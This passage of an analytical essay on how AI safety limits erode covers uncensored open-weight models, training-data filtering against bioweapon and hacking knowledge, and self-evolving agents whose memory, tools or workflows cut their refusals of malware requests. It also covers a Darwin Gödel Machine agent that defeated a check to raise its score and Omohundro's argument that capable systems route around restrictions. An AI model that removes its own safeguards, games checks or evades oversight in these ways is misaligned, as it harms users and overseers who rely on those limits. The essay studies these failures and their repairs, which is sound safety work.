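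Two surveys from the year before produced similar totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000, or about 1.7%. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories. These two counts were made within months of each other and differ by 3,000, so the slightly higher figure for 2026 is weak evidence of a trend. Growth within a single survey is better evidence. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, new uncensored models per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, doubling about every five months.

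The 2026 survey found its candidates mainly by searching for telltale words and checking the pages of known producers. That works for people who advertise their changes, but it would miss the travel company, which doesn't know its model has changed, and anyone who keeps an altered model private.

### Have altered copies displaced the originals?

Thousands of altered copies can exist while nearly everyone uses the originals. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. This figure overstates the demand for altered copies because the list includes some ordinary base models, such as Mistral-7B, that many people download for other reasons.

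*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pretraining and 4% to compressed models. These categories cover adaptations for every purpose, so deliberately uncensored models probably account for a small part of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered about 2 million models on the site, and 12,000 uncensored repositories would be 0.6% of that.

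Downloads are only a rough measure of use, since one download might supply an app with thousands of customers and another might be deleted the same day. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the main open models, also counts the tokens they generate on OpenRouter, a popular service for running them. The closest comparable evidence for altered models comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which found 1,643 applications on GitHub that build in, recommend or default to one. Some users of these applications may never have chosen an uncensored model themselves.

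On this evidence, altered copies have not displaced the originals, probably because refusals inconvenience most users too little to make them switch. Someone who wants help with spreadsheets may never encounter a refusal, so the growth advantage g of an uncensored version is close to zero for that person. Developers also keep releasing better models, and altered copies lack those improvements until someone alters the newer model.

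Displacement is the wrong measure for the most serious misuse, however, because a person who wants to build a weapon needs only one working altered copy, even if every other user prefers the original. Refusals fail against a determined person once an altered copy is easy to find. They still work on people who ask for something harmful on impulse and don't look for another model.

Accidental loss of refusals may well affect more people than deliberate removal does. The 21% of downloads that go to fine-tuned models could include many whose makers never checked whether the models still refused requests. It could also include models fine-tuned to refuse more, so the percentage doesn't show how common the problem is.

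### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted a limit that would survive further training, so they tried to produce models that had never learned the biology most useful for making a biological weapon. They tested the models for harmless knowledge from related subjects, such as the genetics of dangerous viruses, assuming that a model without it would also lack the dangerous knowledge.

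Their filter began with a list of technical terms taken from 24,453 documents on these subjects. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The strict version discarded the rest, removing 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In a less strict version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the final stage and approved about half of them. Filtering with both steps used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

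They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice exam, against 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a separate test that never showed the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but there circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge better than filtering did.

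The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities, as measured by tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. If the same is true of larger models, developers can limit a model's knowledge this way with very little loss of other abilities.

The gap in knowledge also lasted much longer than a refusal. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted learning it. The best safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge, because unrelated text can make a model stop refusing without teaching it virology.

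Ten thousand training steps is still not very much, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and somebody who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle. The dataset they used for the attack belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to get. But if the first group to restore the knowledge then published its model, other groups wouldn't have to pay for the material.

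### What missing knowledge doesn't prevent

Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of an AI model and tested their models with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

Circuit breaking partly made up for this weakness, because it kept the models from using dangerous information even when it was in the prompt. The two methods together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. No defense that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents containing the information.

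They answer that a model adds little if it only repeats a passage its user could have found with a search engine. That is reasonable when the user needs a single fact, but I find it less convincing for a capable model that could read fifty papers and work out which methods fit together. Their multiple-choice questions didn't measure that kind of help.

Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of limits than others. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful writing from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Detailed scientific knowledge, by contrast, comes from a small share of the documents, which a developer can find and remove. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology,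 but this gave no clear improvement over filtering alone.

The models were small by current standards, weren't trained as chatbots, and weren't competitive even with others of their size. The experiments therefore couldn't show whether a company would filter a model it needed to sell.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps from 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. According to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi site, the model is a version of July's Kimi K3 with far more training after the initial stage.

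According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as extra training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

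Moonshot measured the effect on its own test. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It gets three attempts. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the scores of two other open-weight models:

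| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

### How much of a limit is 81%?

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot therefore published a model that is far better at hacking than the one it replaced, though somewhat worse than it would have been without the removal.

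A persistent attacker could make up much of the difference by trying again. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, solving 81% of tasks within three attempts would mean succeeding about 42.5% of the time, because 1 − 0.575³ = 0.81. With five attempts, the released model would solve 94%, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary, and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries, so this calculation makes the limit look weaker than it is. But someone who runs the model on their own machines can make as many attempts as their time and hardware allow.

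The removal looks more useful when Kimi K3.1 Pro is compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. On Moonshot's test, an unfiltered Kimi would have been better at hacking than V4.1-Flash, and the released version is worse. The removal therefore kept Moonshot from giving attackers a stronger model than DeepSeek had already published. By the same reasoning, attackers lost little, because they could use V4.1-Flash instead.

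Moonshot defends the release by pointing out that closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking. It thinks such abilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, for example by checking old software that nobody else reviews. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on tests by British and American government institutes, in which Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the overall scores as 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% on average for the leading US models.

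But an open model is more dangerous than a closed one with the same score. The owner of a closed model can watch for attacks and ban the accounts behind them. Nobody can do that once an attacker has a copy of an open model, and the attacker can easily train away its refusals. The only limit Moonshot could expect to last is a lack of skill, and its model still has most of the skill.

That is probably because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, finding where it breaks and writing a program that takes advantage of the mistake. A good programmer already has most of these skills. The biology in *Deep Ignorance* was easier to leave out because it came from a small part of the training text and few customers would miss it. To make Kimi K3.1 Pro much worse at hacking, Moonshot might have had to make it worse at coding, one of its main selling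 points.

### The limited model still competed

Kimi K3.1 Pro did well despite the removal. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index when it came out. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and that Moonshot charged half as much. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was better at hacking, but Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above it overall, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

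Kimi still led the open-weight models on 3 December. It had 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time, while the best closed model had 368. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

These results show that a company can leave some hacking material out of its training data and still lead its part of the market. The removal may still have had disadvantages. Moonshot compared versions with and without the removed data on hacking, not ordinary coding, and the large amount of extra training could hide a small loss. A security firm that wants a model to test its own defences might also prefer DeepSeek's. But the rest of the training must have outweighed any general disadvantage, so the results are better evidence about a partial limit with small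 disadvantages than about one that would make hacking truly difficult.

### Has anyone restored the missing skill?

There is no public evidence that anyone has succeeded, but the weights had been available for only a month by early December, and criminals who did succeed would have no reason to announce it.

Restoring it would also be expensive for most people. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* puts the weights of Kimi K3, the new model's base, at about 1.5 terabytes, and few individuals own the hardware to run or retrain a model that large. Good training material may be less of an obstacle than it was in *Deep Ignorance*, because people publish a great deal about software flaws so that others can fix them. An attacker might not need to retrain the model at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, enough for a lot of security documentation, and the filtered biology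 models did well when given the right passage. Nobody appears to have tested whether this works for hacking, which depends more on practice than on looking up facts.

The incentive to restore the skill is weak for now, since anyone who tried could expect to regain at most about ten points on a test where a rival open model already scores higher. A restored copy would also have to compete with Moonshot's next model, and Kimi K3's successor followed it by only three months.

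Moonshot can drop the limit more easily than anyone else, by leaving the security data in when it trains that next model. A Chinese government proposal from October may give it a reason to keep the limit. The proposal would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that search for software flaws. It came only about a week before the launch, so Moonshot must have already removed the data by then.

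## Agents that modify themselves

Moonshot's engineers limited their model on purpose, but an agent that modifies itself can lose a limit without anyone deciding to remove it. The owner may find out only when the agent carries out a request it used to refuse.

### What a self-improving system would protect

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, discussed a chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software. The robot has a strong reason to make itself more efficient, because a faster algorithm would help it in every later game. A change to its goal would last just as long, but would be a disaster by the standard of its present goal. For example, a book-loving agent that came to like burning books would work against everything it now aims for. Omohundro therefore expected self-improving systems to guard their goals while rewriting almost everything else.

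Omohundro allowed for three unusual cases in which a system might change its own goal. The goal might refer to the contents of the system's own memory. The system might adopt a costly commitment to retaliate, to deter attackers. And if the goal took up a lot of storage, the system might delete the parts it never expected to use. Omohundro thought this last case unlikely, but an agent that only ever receives bug reports could lose a rule against writing malware in a similar way.

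He had little faith in restrictions that were not part of a system's goal. Designers might block access to the system's code or give it an aversion to changing itself. But if a change served the goal, a capable system would look for a way around the restriction, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden computation. On this view, a limit lasts if it is part of what the system is trying to achieve.

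Stuart Armstrong applied similar reasoning to tool AI in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. This step needn't be explicit in the plan. It could happen as a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

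Some readers replied that a tool told to do a finite job and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that keeps going. The response was that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't restrict what the plan contains. That is correct, but somebody still has to carry out the plan, and the argument assumes the tool can model its own conversion into an agent and rank it against other options. Another reader asked how to stop people from adding agency themselves when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This concern fits the history of ChatGPT better than Armstrong's scenario does, since OpenAI added browsing and code execution without needing a chatbot to propose them.

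### Would a myopic agent keep its myopia?

Omohundro's argument for goal protection assumes a system that gives weight to the future. A myopic system gives the future no weight, so its own aims give it no reason to preserve its myopia. Suppose a myopic coding agent can make one of two edits to its own code. The first saves a second on the current task and leaves its planning horizon unchanged. The second saves two seconds but also makes every later version plan ahead. The second edit is better by the agent's own measure because all its drawbacks come later.

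Other limits also restrict what a system does now without giving it the aim that its successors should have the same restriction. An agent with low initiative acts only on request, but this allows it to add a feature that wakes it every half hour if a user asks for one. A trained refusal to write malware applies to requests for malware, not to an edit to the agent's notes that makes refusals rarer.

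But the benefits of better code also come mostly later, so a fully myopic agent has little reason to rewrite itself or to spend effort getting round a barrier. It will rewrite itself only if a developer asks for changes, rewards them at once, or selects among the results, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A developer can also immediately penalise any edit that weakens the limit, which gives even a myopic agent a reason to leave the limit alone. However, such edits are hard to recognise, since few will be as obvious as a changed discount factor.

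This is reasoning from definitions. Experiments on self-evolving agents have mostly tested refusals, which are easier to count than planning horizons.

### Four ways to change an agent

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that leads to unintended harm. They looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

Shao and colleagues tested systems that modify their own model by training it on tasks they create. One of these, Absolute-Zero, invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. The researchers compared four Absolute-Zero models with the models they started from, using HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share of requests handled safely fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the models had refused about a third of requests for malicious code before self-training, but refused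 only 0.6% and 5.0% afterwards. The researchers also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and sets itself progressively harder exercises. Its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, after training it carried out a request to insert a horrific picture into a video to startle viewers, which it had previously declined.

The memory test is the most striking. Shao and colleagues built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and let it learn from 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds. The agent kept notes on strategies from its past work, but the model's parameters never changed. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the notes and 54.4% with them. Harmful completions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or from one request to 33. With the notes, the remaining quarter of requests led to neither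 refusals nor successes, presumably because the code was incomplete or wrong. Meanwhile, the agent's success rate on the software problems rose from 46% to 60%.

A second memory test concerned bad habits instead of refusals. Agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance received records of which past actions had earned high ratings, then a new query. In one run of 40 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the ratings against somebody's interests in 39 and GPT-5 in 14. Gemini told a person with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. No model acted against anyone's interests without the records. But Shao and colleagues wrote these records by hand to make the bad action look successful, so the test shows how a misleading history can affect an agent, but not how often one arises. They also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved well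 until about the sixtieth, shortly after it earned a high rating for granting a refund it should have refused.

In one test of tool-making, agents received 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task, an agent might write a small program, such as one that unpacks an archive, and in the second it could reuse the program on a file that might be booby-trapped. On average across eight models, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. In another test, agents had to package software from the internet into tools, and even the best model refused only 7.3% of 371 projects with hidden malicious code. Both results are worrying, but neither test compared an agent before and after self-evolution, so they are evidence of careless programming rather than of an eroded limit.

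The workflow test used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. Over 20 rounds on coding problems, it turned a single call to the model Qwen2.5-72B into a process that makes three attempts and picks one. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Generating three attempts and selecting one looks harmless, but it could sharply reduce refusals. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three refuse only 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. A selector that picks detailed answers over refusals would return a refusal only in those cases. Attempts at the same request tend to agree, so this probably isn't the full explanation, but Shao and colleagues did find that the selector chose more detailed and more harmful code.

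### Learning to act

The changes improved the agents' work, and nothing in the process rewarded the restriction. One could write the score behind an update as

score = tasks completed + λ × harmful requests refused

where λ (lambda) is the weight given to refusals. In these experiments λ was zero. Raising it would not have been enough, either, because the coding problems contained no harmful requests, so every version would have earned the same zero from the second term. The test has to include occasions for the limit to apply.

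Refusals fell by 45 points in three rounds because the notes that made the agent better at coding also made it more likely to comply. This kind of loss is different from competition between limited and unlimited versions. Refusing to write malware doesn't slow an agent down when it is fixing ordinary bugs, so the market model would predict that refusals survive almost indefinitely.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. They let agents based on seven models learn from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven became less safe, and the more past experiences an agent retrieved, the less safe it became. Longer prompts can change how models behave, so Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the experiences with extra instructions of the same length. On a set of harmful web tasks,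 GPT-4o's rate of harmful completions rose from 37% to 51% with the experiences, but only to 38% with the extra instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 22% with the experiences and stayed at 17% with the extra instructions.

They also read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most of the retrieved experiences described how to complete a task, such as putting an object in a cupboard. A record of completed tasks contains many examples of an agent carrying on and few of it stopping.

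### Other explanations for the lost refusals

Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in skill. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, depending on the model, experience mainly taught the agent to format its commands correctly. Before that, it had been failing at the harmful task rather than refusing it. A higher rate of harmful completions therefore overstates how far a deliberate limit has weakened. Refusal rates are a better measure, which is one reason to give more weight to the Qwen3-Coder result.

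Absolute-Zero started from base models, which have had little or no safety training, so most of them had no strong limit to lose. A model that refuses a third of malware requests isn't a convincing example of a deliberately limited design. Qwen3-Coder, which refused nearly all of them, is a much better example.

Sample sizes vary widely. A fall of 4.5 points on HarmBench is 18 requests out of 400 and could be chance, but the same model's fall from 75.4% to 69.2% on a set of more than 21,000 could not be. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, an agent with memory made up results ten percentage points more often when its tools were broken, a difference of three cases out of 30.

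Changes in the prompt may explain part of the memory result. The agent without notes received one sentence calling it a helpful coding assistant, while the agent with notes was also told to use what it had learned to complete the task. Before any evolution, Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% of malware requests in one set-up and 46.3% in another, so wording alone can apparently shift the figure by ten points, but it would need a much larger effect to explain the full 45-point fall.

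Self-evolution also adds less than it might seem to what was already known about fine-tuning by people. Shao and colleagues took Absolute-Zero's correct solutions and used them to fine-tune the same starting model in the ordinary way. Its score on HarmBench fell further than it had under self-training, to 52.25% instead of 63.5%. However, an agent that learns from its daily work can go through this process without an engineer who might test the result.

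### Repairs

Shao and colleagues tried simple fixes for each route. They retrained one Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour. They told the memory agent that its notes were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. In the workflow, they told the selector to avoid unsafe answers.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After self-evolution | After repair | Share of the loss restored |
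|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Success on the coding problems stayed at 60% after the memory repair, so the agent's owner would have had no reason to reject it. But the repair reversed less than a third of the loss. A warning worked better against malicious software from the internet, raising the share of projects one model refused from 7.3% to 69.0%.

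Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside the agent's other experiences. This largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agent also refused more harmless tasks. Here the limit does reduce how many tasks the agent completes, so an update process that scores only completed tasks would tend to discard the stored refusals.

### SEABench

A before-and-after comparison can't show which failures self-evolution caused, since an agent may behave differently each time it runs. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *SEABENCH* by pairing each evolving agent with an otherwise identical one that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to invented emails, calendars, bank records and health information. Each of 48 sequences had five tasks the evolving agent could learn from, followed by five safety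 tests with learning switched off. Depending on the sequence, the evolving agent could rewrite its standing instructions, its memory or its tools, but never the model's parameters.

The learning tasks were harmless and pushed the agents towards speed or completeness. The agents received feedback on whether they had completed the tasks, but not on safety. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if somebody switched that option on, whereas hiding them had previously been the default. Other agents turned an instruction that suited one job into a rule for all future jobs.

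Das and colleagues ran the sequences with three models. The evolving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed agents failed none. This comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because an automated search had rewritten the tests to find cases where the evolving agent failed and the fixed one didn't. Across every version of a test that the search tried, the evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%).

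In 591 of those attempts both agents failed, so more than half of the evolving agents' failures also occurred without self-evolution. The remaining difference of eight points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it too comes from tests designed to find failures and probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. An AI judge also decided whether each final failure followed from an earlier self-modification. The paired comparison supports attributing the difference to self-evolution as a whole. Attributing it to a particular note or tool would require removing only that item and rerunning the test, which Das and colleagues leave to later work.

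Evolving agents completed 47.2% of the final tests, compared with 35.7% for fixed ones, so an owner who looked only at finished work would keep the evolving agent. Changes to tools were the most dangerous, with failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for changes to standing instructions and 37% for changes to memory. The failure rate also depended on the model, at 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 61% for Kimi K2.5.

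### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In most of these experiments, a single agent accumulated changes, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, added selection among many versions. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on coding tasks. The underlying language model stays the same.

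After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, while the first agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. At that pace, the 110 cycles in the earlier market example would take less than three weeks.

The process discarded any new version that did not run or could no longer edit code, so every agent in the archive had both abilities. A developer could protect refusals in the same way, by discarding any version that fails a safety test. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in their agents, but the scores that guided selection measured only coding. One improvement the system discovered was to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, much like the change that accompanied the fall in refusals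 in AFlow.

The best agent's improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues had not used during the search, the evolved code scored 59.5% and the original code scored 19.0%. Harmful changes to an agent's code may also carry over to a new model, so a vendor that installs a safer model won't necessarily undo them.

Later agents leave less time for testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a job.

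### Limits outside the agent's reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the program that chose parents and maintained the archive, so that program stayed the same for all 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed to save computing power, not as a safeguard, and they suggest letting the agent edit it in future work. They also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and suggest building in an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. In a side experiment, one version improved its score by defeating a check instead of solving the problem. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the checking code, so an outside check may need to be hidden from agents as well as protected from their edits.

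*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of outside checks. It studies agents that save successful procedures as reusable "skills". In one example, a user has an agent set up a project to send private configuration files to an outside address, and asks it to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the usual set-up, and the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the files.

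Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of learning skills. Each agent worked through nine malicious and nine harmless tasks, then three harmless ones in a fresh session where only the skills remained. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the fresh session.

They then put a separate checker around the learning process of one agent, OpenClaw. The checker examines each new skill and deletes or narrows unsafe steps, but never adds steps. It also ranks risky skills lower when the agent searches for one, and retires those that cause harm. Harm in the fresh session fell from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, while success on harmless tasks during learning stayed within 0.4 points. But the checker removed some steps that later tasks needed. A gentler version allowed slightly more harm, 5.3%, and kept success in the fresh session within 1.3 points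 of the unchecked agent's.

This is much better than the one-sentence warnings did, and the loss in performance is small enough that a company might accept it. Das and colleagues had some success with a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before its answer goes out. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on flawed tools, where it caught only 55% of the harmful outputs, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the program it runs.

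These results don't refute Omohundro's prediction, which concerned systems capable enough to recognize a barrier as an obstacle and plan around it. The agents in Mao and colleagues' experiment had no incentive to defeat the checker. The results show that outside checks can stop a limit from eroding by accident, which is how most of the limits in these experiments were lost.

### From the laboratory to products

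All these results come from laboratories. Mao and colleagues used the software of real products, including Claude Code and Codex, but ran all of it on another company's model, MiniMax-M2.7, so their results are weak evidence of how Claude Code behaves with Claude. Nearly half of the tasks in each sequence were malicious, far more than in a normal month of work. SEABench tested recent commercial models, but in a simulated life that an automated search had filled with difficult cases. No published study seems to measure how often agents in everyday use lose a limit through their own learning.

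Some products already have the necessary features, however. Hermes, another of the agents that Mao and colleagues tested, has built-in skill learning, so its users can start the process without setting up an experiment. Shao and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a self-evolving agent record every change, test it before use and be able to restore an earlier version. They also want a person to review any change to a safety constraint. Such reviews should work if they are rare, but users who approve nearly every permission prompt would probably approve most of these changes too.

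Limits that an agent loses through memory or skills are easier to restore than limits lost through fine-tuning, because the trained refusals are still in the model. Deleting the notes from Shao and colleagues' coding agent would restore its 99.4% refusal rate on malware requests, though the agent would also lose the 14 points it had gained on software problems. Each user's agent also learns separately, so a limit that disappears in one can remain in all the others. This protection weakens once a company copies the skills of its most productive agent to everyone else's.

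## Safety equipment on trucks, factory machines, a radiotherapy device and airliners

Most of the AI limits described so far are a few years old. Engineers have fitted safety equipment to vehicles and machinery for much longer, so the record of its use covers more owners, more accidents and more attempts to stop people from removing the equipment.

### Diesel trucks without emission controls

A modern American diesel pickup has filters and catalysts that clean its exhaust, and software that controls how the engine burns fuel. With this equipment, a new truck emits about a fiftieth as much nitrogen oxides as was standard in the 1980s. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. Manufacturers more than doubled the trucks' power over the same period, so the controls didn't stop trucks from improving.

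Some truck owners still remove emission controls to avoid the time and expense of maintaining them, and others do it to get more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. They usually use a "delete tune", a file that reprograms the engine to run without the controls and keeps the warning light off.

The main evidence on how many owners remove emission controls is *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report by enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency. They studied the sales records of companies under investigation and counted each delete tune sold as one truck, because a tune normally works on only one vehicle at a time. On this basis, they estimated that owners had removed all the emission controls from more than 550,000 heavier pickups in about ten years, or roughly 15% of those that originally had them. Half of the trucks were no more than three years old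 when this was done, so many owners didn't wait for the equipment to wear out.

Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, or about a ton each, and 5,000 tons of particles. EPA equates this to adding 9 million unaltered pickups to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck. In EPA's own tests, altered trucks emitted 30 to 300 times the normal amount of nitrogen oxides. The 16-fold average is lower partly because EPA used cautious figures for models it hadn't tested. For one engine, it assumed that removing the emissions controls only tripled emissions.

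EPA stresses that the 15% isn't a national rate. The figure leaves out trucks with only some of their controls removed and twelve product lines for which investigators had no sales data. But some buyers may never have installed the software, and others may have restored their trucks later.

The pollution spreads over everyone who lives near a road, so the owner bears almost none of the harm. In the earlier survival condition, s is therefore close to zero unless the law raises it. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty for an individual was $4,819. If removal saves an owner $2,000 after the cost of the work, the maximum penalty deters removal only if the owner's chance of having to pay it is above about 41%.

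EPA therefore concentrated on suppliers. Its estimate covers the products of 28 companies, an average of about 20,000 trucks each, so closing one supplier could prevent more tampering than many roadside checks. By late 2020 the agency had settled more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. It made such cases a national priority during Donald Trump's first term.

The penalties were often small compared with sales. Guillén (2026) reports in *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* that one man and his company faced $10 million in fines and civil penalties over more than 250,000 devices, or at most $40 per device. Reichley (2026), in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*, describes a business that charged up to $4,500 a truck and took in $4.3 million over two years. Its owner was fined $25,000. He also received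 four months in prison, which a supplier can't treat as an ordinary business expense.

The federal government has since given up that threat. In November 2025 Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months. In January 2026, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over defeat devices. The department argued that tampering with a truck's diagnostic software can only be a civil offence, an untested argument that EPA's career lawyers disagreed with. Trump pardoned nine more people in July.

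Removing the controls is still illegal, and suppliers still risk civil penalties. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) warns that violations remain expensive. A later president could resume prosecutions without changing any regulation, but a truck that loses its filter this year may run without it for another twenty years.

Another proposal would affect trucks whose emission controls are intact. Many diesel engines need a fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, and if the tank runs dry, the software cuts the engine's power. This gives the owner a personal reason to keep the emission control working. Wolfe (2026), in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, reports that EPA proposed in July to end the power cuts, which truckers find troublesome. The proposal was still under review in mid-November, according to Clark (2026), in *What fleets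 need to know about EPA’s proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*.

Eight environmental and legal groups calculated in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 would rise by as much as 38%. The groups were arguing against the proposal, and the 2% is an assumption, not a forecast. Still, the calculation shows how a limit that nearly everyone keeps can fail if the few who drop it do enough damage.

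A delete tune suppresses the fault codes, so a garage that only reads the truck's own diagnostic system may not notice that the filter is missing. Looking for the filter or measuring the exhaust works better but takes more time and equipment.

### Guards on factory machines

The person who removes a machine guard often risks their own fingers. Many machine tools have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens its door. A worker can bypass the switch with a wire and then reach inside while the machine is running.

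German accident insurers knew from their investigations that people often bypassed protective devices on machines, but they had no reliable figures and didn't know the motives. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues set out to provide both in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). They collected 940 questionnaires on metalworking companies, with questions about which kinds of guard people bypassed and in which operating modes. Safety advisers filled in a longer questionnaire about particular cases they had found in workplaces.

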